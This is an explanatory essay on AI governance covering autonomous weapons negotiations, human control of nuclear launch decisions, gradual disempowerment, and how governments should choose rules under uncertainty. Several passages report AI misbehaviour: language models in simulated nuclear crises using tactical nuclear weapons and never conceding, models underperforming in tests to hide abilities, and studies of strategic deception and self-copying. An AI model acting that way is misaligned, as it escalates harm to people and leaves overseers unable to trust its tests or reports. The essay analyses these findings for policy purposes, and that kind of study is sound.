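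Governments have discussed rules on AI weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

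The conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. On the last night, delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", mainly to satisfy Russia. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty, reports that the agreed task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) adds that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

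Governments have agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, but the process will place no legal limit on them before 2028, and any one party can block a binding text then. The countries that want a treaty could write one outside it, as others did for landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty bound most of the world and made landmines less acceptable. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could also lose members that feel threatened, particularly if these weapons prove decisive in battle.

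### Nuclear decisions and simulated crises

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest example of one that people should not delegate to AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to assess the warning. He correctly reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, a belief that did not come from the satellite system.

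The United States, Britain and France all pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two countries' first joint statement on the subject. Russia did not join it. These are political promises with no inspections.

The promises also don't fully cover the steps before the final decision. A president may decide personally while relying on AI that identified the attack, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the possible responses. The American pledge goes further than most because it covers the steps critical to informing the president as well as the order. But a foreign government has no way to check whether the people at those steps do more than pass on the software's output.

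In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model predicted what its opponent would do, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

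At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never made a concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no time limit and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The 95% figure is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the US and China and had older language models simulate teams in the same position. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but sometimes more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The discussions the models simulated were implausibly harmonious. Describing the simulated players as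 pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the models' choices.

Neither study shows how likely AI would be to start a real nuclear war. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the crisis as a game to win, and newer versions have since replaced them. No government is known to let a language model order a launch. Still, the experiments give a reason to worry about using models as advisers, especially alongside the evidence on automation bias. A model that rarely suggests concessions could narrow a leader's options even if the leader makes the final choice. A sensible rule would require human advisers to prepare their own options before they see the model's.

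### When institutions no longer need people

Handing decisions to AI can also be dangerous when no single decision matters much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through many small, reasonable choices to use AI. Unlike a coup, this could happen without anyone planning it.

One argument is that institutions serve people now partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. An institution that treats people badly enough may lose their help. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the institution no longer needs that help, and competition pushes it to replace people.

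In rich countries, about half of government revenue comes from individual income taxes and social security contributions, so governments have a financial interest in people being healthy, educated and employed. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would have less reason to care about its citizens' welfare, much as some oil states can neglect or repress their citizens because their revenue comes from oil.

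When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for looser rules, and AI-produced media can persuade voters to accept them. People might keep the right to vote while officials no longer understand the systems they nominally run, or cannot switch them off without wrecking the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction.

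Losing economic importance doesn't automatically mean losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have great political power in many democracies because they vote and own property. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers. No country has yet had an economy that needs almost nobody, so these examples can't show whether people would keep their political power in one.

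Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI assistants would see the danger and ask the assistants to help prevent it. This is plausible if the problem is ignorance, but if it is competition, the assistants would have to help people agree on rules that bind everyone, and nobody knows whether they could.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much economic and political activity happens without people, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue. But oversight can become a formality, and a country that limits AI on its own may lose business to countries that don't. A tax meant to reduce the government's dependence on AI companies could also increase it. Paying some of the revenue directly to citizens, as Alaska does with part of its oil wealth, would at least give voters an income that officials could not easily take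 away.

### The argument over ceding decisions to AI

Leaders of AI companies have disagreed in public about how much decision-making people should eventually hand over to AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

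Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

It can be reasonable to let AI systems make some decisions, especially when people can check the results and take the decisions back. If an AI system diagnoses a disease more accurately than any doctor, a rule that lets a doctor overrule it may lead to avoidable deaths. Patients can also see whether they recover, and a hospital can stop using a system that fails. Foreign policy is riskier to hand over because it is much harder to tell whether an AI system has chosen the right policy, and a government that has dismissed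 its diplomats can't quickly take the job back.

Amodei's distinction also becomes less clear as AI does more tasks. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but a system that decides all of them, and whose errors only another AI system can find, is doing much of the governing. A law could require an agency to keep enough trained staff to check a random sample of decisions and to run the service without the AI for a while. These staff would cost money every year, and the agency would be tempted to cut them whenever the system seemed to be working well.

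## How should governments choose when a rule could raise or lower risk?

Governments have to decide on most AI rules before anyone knows whether the rules will help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt a useless or harmful rule and struggle to get rid of it, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

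The evidence arrives slowly for several reasons. Tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in real use, and developers keep much of what they know private. Companies also have little incentive to study harms that fall on other people. Meanwhile, the best models improve month by month, but a major law usually takes years.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems uncontrollable, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous properties, nobody may ever be able to show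 this, because a realistic test would be too dangerous. The studies also cover only systems available up to mid-2025, about a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same problem in 1980. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people can easily control a technology early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology is entrenched and control is "costly and slow".

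Collingridge put more faith in making decisions that are easy to correct than in predicting harms sooner. People can discover mistakes in such decisions quickly and fix them cheaply. He therefore preferred many small projects to a few huge ones, and wanted societies to keep several technologies available so that they never depended on one. Nuclear power and the US space shuttle did badly by this standard because they took years to build and tied up a lot of money.

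Rules can also become hard to change, because companies hire staff to comply with them, officials build careers on enforcing them, and firms that benefit lobby to keep them. A government therefore faces Collingridge's dilemma with its own law as well as with the technology. His advice to keep mistakes correctable also helps little if the first mistake is fatal.

### Four approaches and their mistakes

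It is hard to guard against one kind of mistake without making another more likely. *Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators overseeing AI companies and finds that measures that deter more unsafe behaviour often also slow companies when the risk is low. Governments can still choose whether they would rather risk allowing unsafe behaviour or slowing companies unnecessarily.

| Approach | Mistake it makes cheap | Mistake it makes costly |
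|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Underestimating the danger | Overestimating the danger |
| Waiting for demonstrated harm | Overestimating the danger | Underestimating the danger |
| Rules with a trigger | Misjudging when the danger will arrive | Misjudging what form it will take |
| Building capacity | Misjudging what form it will take | Misjudging how soon it will arrive |

### Precaution

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might endanger the public until somebody proves it safe. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call this bad policy because it ignores the harm that the prohibition may do. They also argue that authoritarian states would continue AI research, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

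The case for precaution is that a society can usually make up for a year of lost progress but can't recover from extinction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the burdens of acting early are often merely additive. For example, a regulator might require extra safeguards after worrying interim test results, because acting may be more expensive or less effective if it waits for the final results. This argument is strong for safeguards that impose little burden but much weaker for a rule that could backfire, as the closure of nuclear plants did.

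Milder versions of precaution are easier to defend. The European Union's version compares the downsides of regulating with the downsides of not regulating. Uuk and colleagues treat weak evidence of an irreversible catastrophe as a reason to pay for better tests, rather than to dismiss the danger or panic.

### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Waiting saves a government from writing rules for problems that never arise. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. Winter and Bullock think the government did better with the early internet, which it mostly left alone.

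Companies can exploit a demand for proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that people used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. The evidence can also come from too few people. In the 1930s, one leading authority's findings resulted in a limit for "safe" lead exposure that turned out to be wrong.

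AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so a government that waits for evidence without requiring disclosure lets the companies influence how long it waits. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study the risks. They list 15 ways to do this and argue that seven governments, including those of the US, China and the EU, could do much more.

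Waiting therefore suits small, visible harms, such as bad tax advice from a chatbot, much better than possible catastrophes.

### Rules with a trigger

A government can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a stated warning sign appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes how a company or regulator might choose a "tripwire" capability, such as a model's ability to replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, and say in advance which safeguards a model with that capability needs. Companies' own capability thresholds work similarly.

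People can agree more easily on a rule that takes effect only when a specified warning sign appears. Someone who thinks AI will never help to make a biological weapon loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it can. But the people who write the rule have to choose a sign that will still be a reliable indicator of the danger when it arrives.

Governments often choose badly, for example by writing rules with thresholds that soon become outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Limits on training computation can also become outdated, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a design that reaches the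 same capability with a hundredth of the training by doing more computation when it is used.

A rule's trigger may last longer if it is based on what a system does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests checking whether a system has access to sensitive infrastructure, runs with reduced safeguards, or does important work the company relies on. An agency could also update the trigger without waiting for the legislature.

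A rule's effect on risk also depends on its burden of proof. Models sometimes perform below their ability in tests, so a rule that applies only after a test proves a dangerous ability may never apply. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models had crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities, and a law could use the same standard. This would produce more false alarms, but a poor test would then call for caution and couldn't be used to escape the rule.

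A trigger can also come too late. In October 2026, Anthropic reportedly gave US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against an advanced model only when a catastrophe was imminent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would have to be at stake, and the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics say this lets technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. The complaint is a little unfair, since any such trigger needs a number. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because officials may not recognise that a catastrophe is imminent until it is too late to prevent it.

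The weakness of vague triggers is that companies can't prepare for them. In November 2026, proposals in California and Congress would have allowed emergency shutdowns of AI systems. None is law yet, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that they don't define what would justify a shutdown. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complains that the Trump administration already blocks frontier models on criteria it doesn't specify.

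### Building the capacity to act later

A trigger is useful only if the government can respond before the danger arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning sign appears 12 months before a dangerous ability and that officials need three months to confirm the sign. If they must then spend 18 months passing a law and hiring inspectors, the rule takes effect nine months too late. If the staff and legal powers are already in place and the response takes four months, officials finish five months before the ability appears.

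Winter and Bullock would therefore have governments prepare now and leave most regulation for later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, and that institutions able to govern it take years to build. Their main proposals are:

- companies report their safety tests and security measures to the government;
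- the law protects employees who warn officials about serious dangers, even when no company has broken a law;
- governments hire far more technical experts and pay for independent testing;
- developers protect their models against theft, with help from the state;
- Congress doesn't override state AI laws until it has something to replace them with.

These measures would cost AI companies little. The Biden administration proposed one reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Governments would pay most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock think they should spend almost without limit. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth the money if it has a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history.

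That last argument is too broad, because it would justify almost any spending on AI, including on measures that work against one another. The case for low-cost reporting and skilled staff doesn't depend on it.

Another objection is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this and answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators. They also decline to recommend wider emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of abuse. This is sensible, but in an emergency, a well-informed agency might still have to ask Congress for the power to stop a company, and Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

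Preparation alone does not slow a race or make a model safer. If dangerous AI is only months away, a government that spends those months hiring has made the same mistake as one that waited. A government could also use preparation as an excuse to delay a rule it already has good reason to adopt.

### Response risk and democratic judgement

Fear of catastrophe can lead governments to do great harm. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this "response risk". They are particularly worried about the "Stomp Reflex", in which a government uses emergency powers to tighten its control. The US adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act helped make mass surveillance possible. The threat of nuclear war likewise led the US to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

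The threat of human extinction can make almost any measure seem justified. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, so that officials can stop anybody from building a world-destroying technology. Cremer and Kemp object that powerful states and companies, which create most of the danger, would control such a system, and that it could produce a permanent dictatorship.

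They also criticise using expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, to choose policies against extinction. If the future might hold trillions of people, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can appear to outweigh a billion lives today. The answer then depends on guesses about very small probabilities, even though the calculation looks scientific.

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to approve major policies and to deliberate, for instance in assemblies, about which risks are worth taking. They argue that a diverse group can solve hard problems better than a group of similar experts, and that people who would bear a risk are unlikely to accept a reckless one. Citizens' assemblies on climate change, for example, have recommended far-reaching measures.

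Public judgement can still go wrong. After Chernobyl, the countries that stopped building nuclear plants were mainly democracies, and that decision probably led to many deaths. An assembly also takes months, which is too slow to respond to an escaped AI system, and people in other countries would have no vote on a danger they share. Citizens are better placed to decide in advance how much risk to accept and which emergency powers to forbid. Experts could then judge whether a particular model exceeds the risk limit.

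Cremer and Kemp criticise their field for rarely considering how to stop dangerous technologies. But a long halt would need intrusive inspections, which carry response risk too.

### When is an uncertain rule worth adopting?

Suppose that a country is considering a strict safety rule. All the numbers here are invented. If rival countries adopt the rule too, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. If they don't, less careful developers take the lead and the risk rises by 2 points. If *p* is the probability that the rivals adopt it, the expected change in risk is

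$$-3p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 5p$$

The rule lowers the expected risk only if *p*, the chance that it works, is more than 40%. In general, if a rule lowers risk by *b* points when it works and raises it by *h* points when it fails, that chance must be more than *h*/(*b* + *h*).

The government doesn't need to know *p* exactly. It only has to judge whether adoption is more or less than 40% likely, which partly answers Cremer and Kemp's objection to guesswork. If it can't tell, it should try to change that likelihood, for instance by negotiating first.

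Now suppose the government can repeal the rule as soon as it sees that its rivals won't follow, so a failure raises the risk by only 0.5 points. The expected change becomes 0.5 − 3.5*p*, and the rule is worth adopting if *p* is more than about 14%.

The government could also wait a year to find out what its rivals will do, and adopt the rule only if they agree to it. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit from 3 points to 2. The table gives the expected change in risk, in percentage points.

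| Chance that rivals adopt the rule | Act now, no early repeal | Act now, early repeal possible | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| 60% | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 80% | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.6 |

If a rule can't be repealed early, acting now is better than waiting only if adoption is more than 67% likely. Allowing early repeal lowers that threshold to 33%. Being able to undo a rule therefore makes it safer to act early, much as Collingridge would have expected.

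A drawback of early repeal is that rivals may refuse to follow a rule they expect to disappear. A permanent rule is better if it has a 50% chance of adoption and a rule that is easy to repeal has less than about a 29% chance.

Repeal may also be harder than it looks. A government can write a law to expire unless the legislature renews it. Congress did this with parts of the Patriot Act, then made most of them permanent in 2006.

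### Questions for any proposal

A government will rarely have good numbers for a calculation like this, but it can still ask what they would depend on.

- **Whom does the rule bind?** A rule may cover developers, deployers, foreign companies or people who download open models. If it misses the people who create most of the danger, strict enforcement won't help much.
- **How will they respond?** Officials should work out the cheapest way to comply and ask whether it would make anyone safer. They could pay a team to look for loopholes before the rule takes effect.
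- **Who takes their place?** If a company slows down or leaves the market, the rule's effect depends on how careful its successor is.
- **What does it reveal?** If two rules reduce risk equally, the one that produces more evidence is better, because it improves the next decision. The government also has to decide in advance what evidence would show that the rule had failed.
- **Can it be undone?** The effects may last longer than the rule, for instance if a foreign rival publishes a model while export controls are in force.
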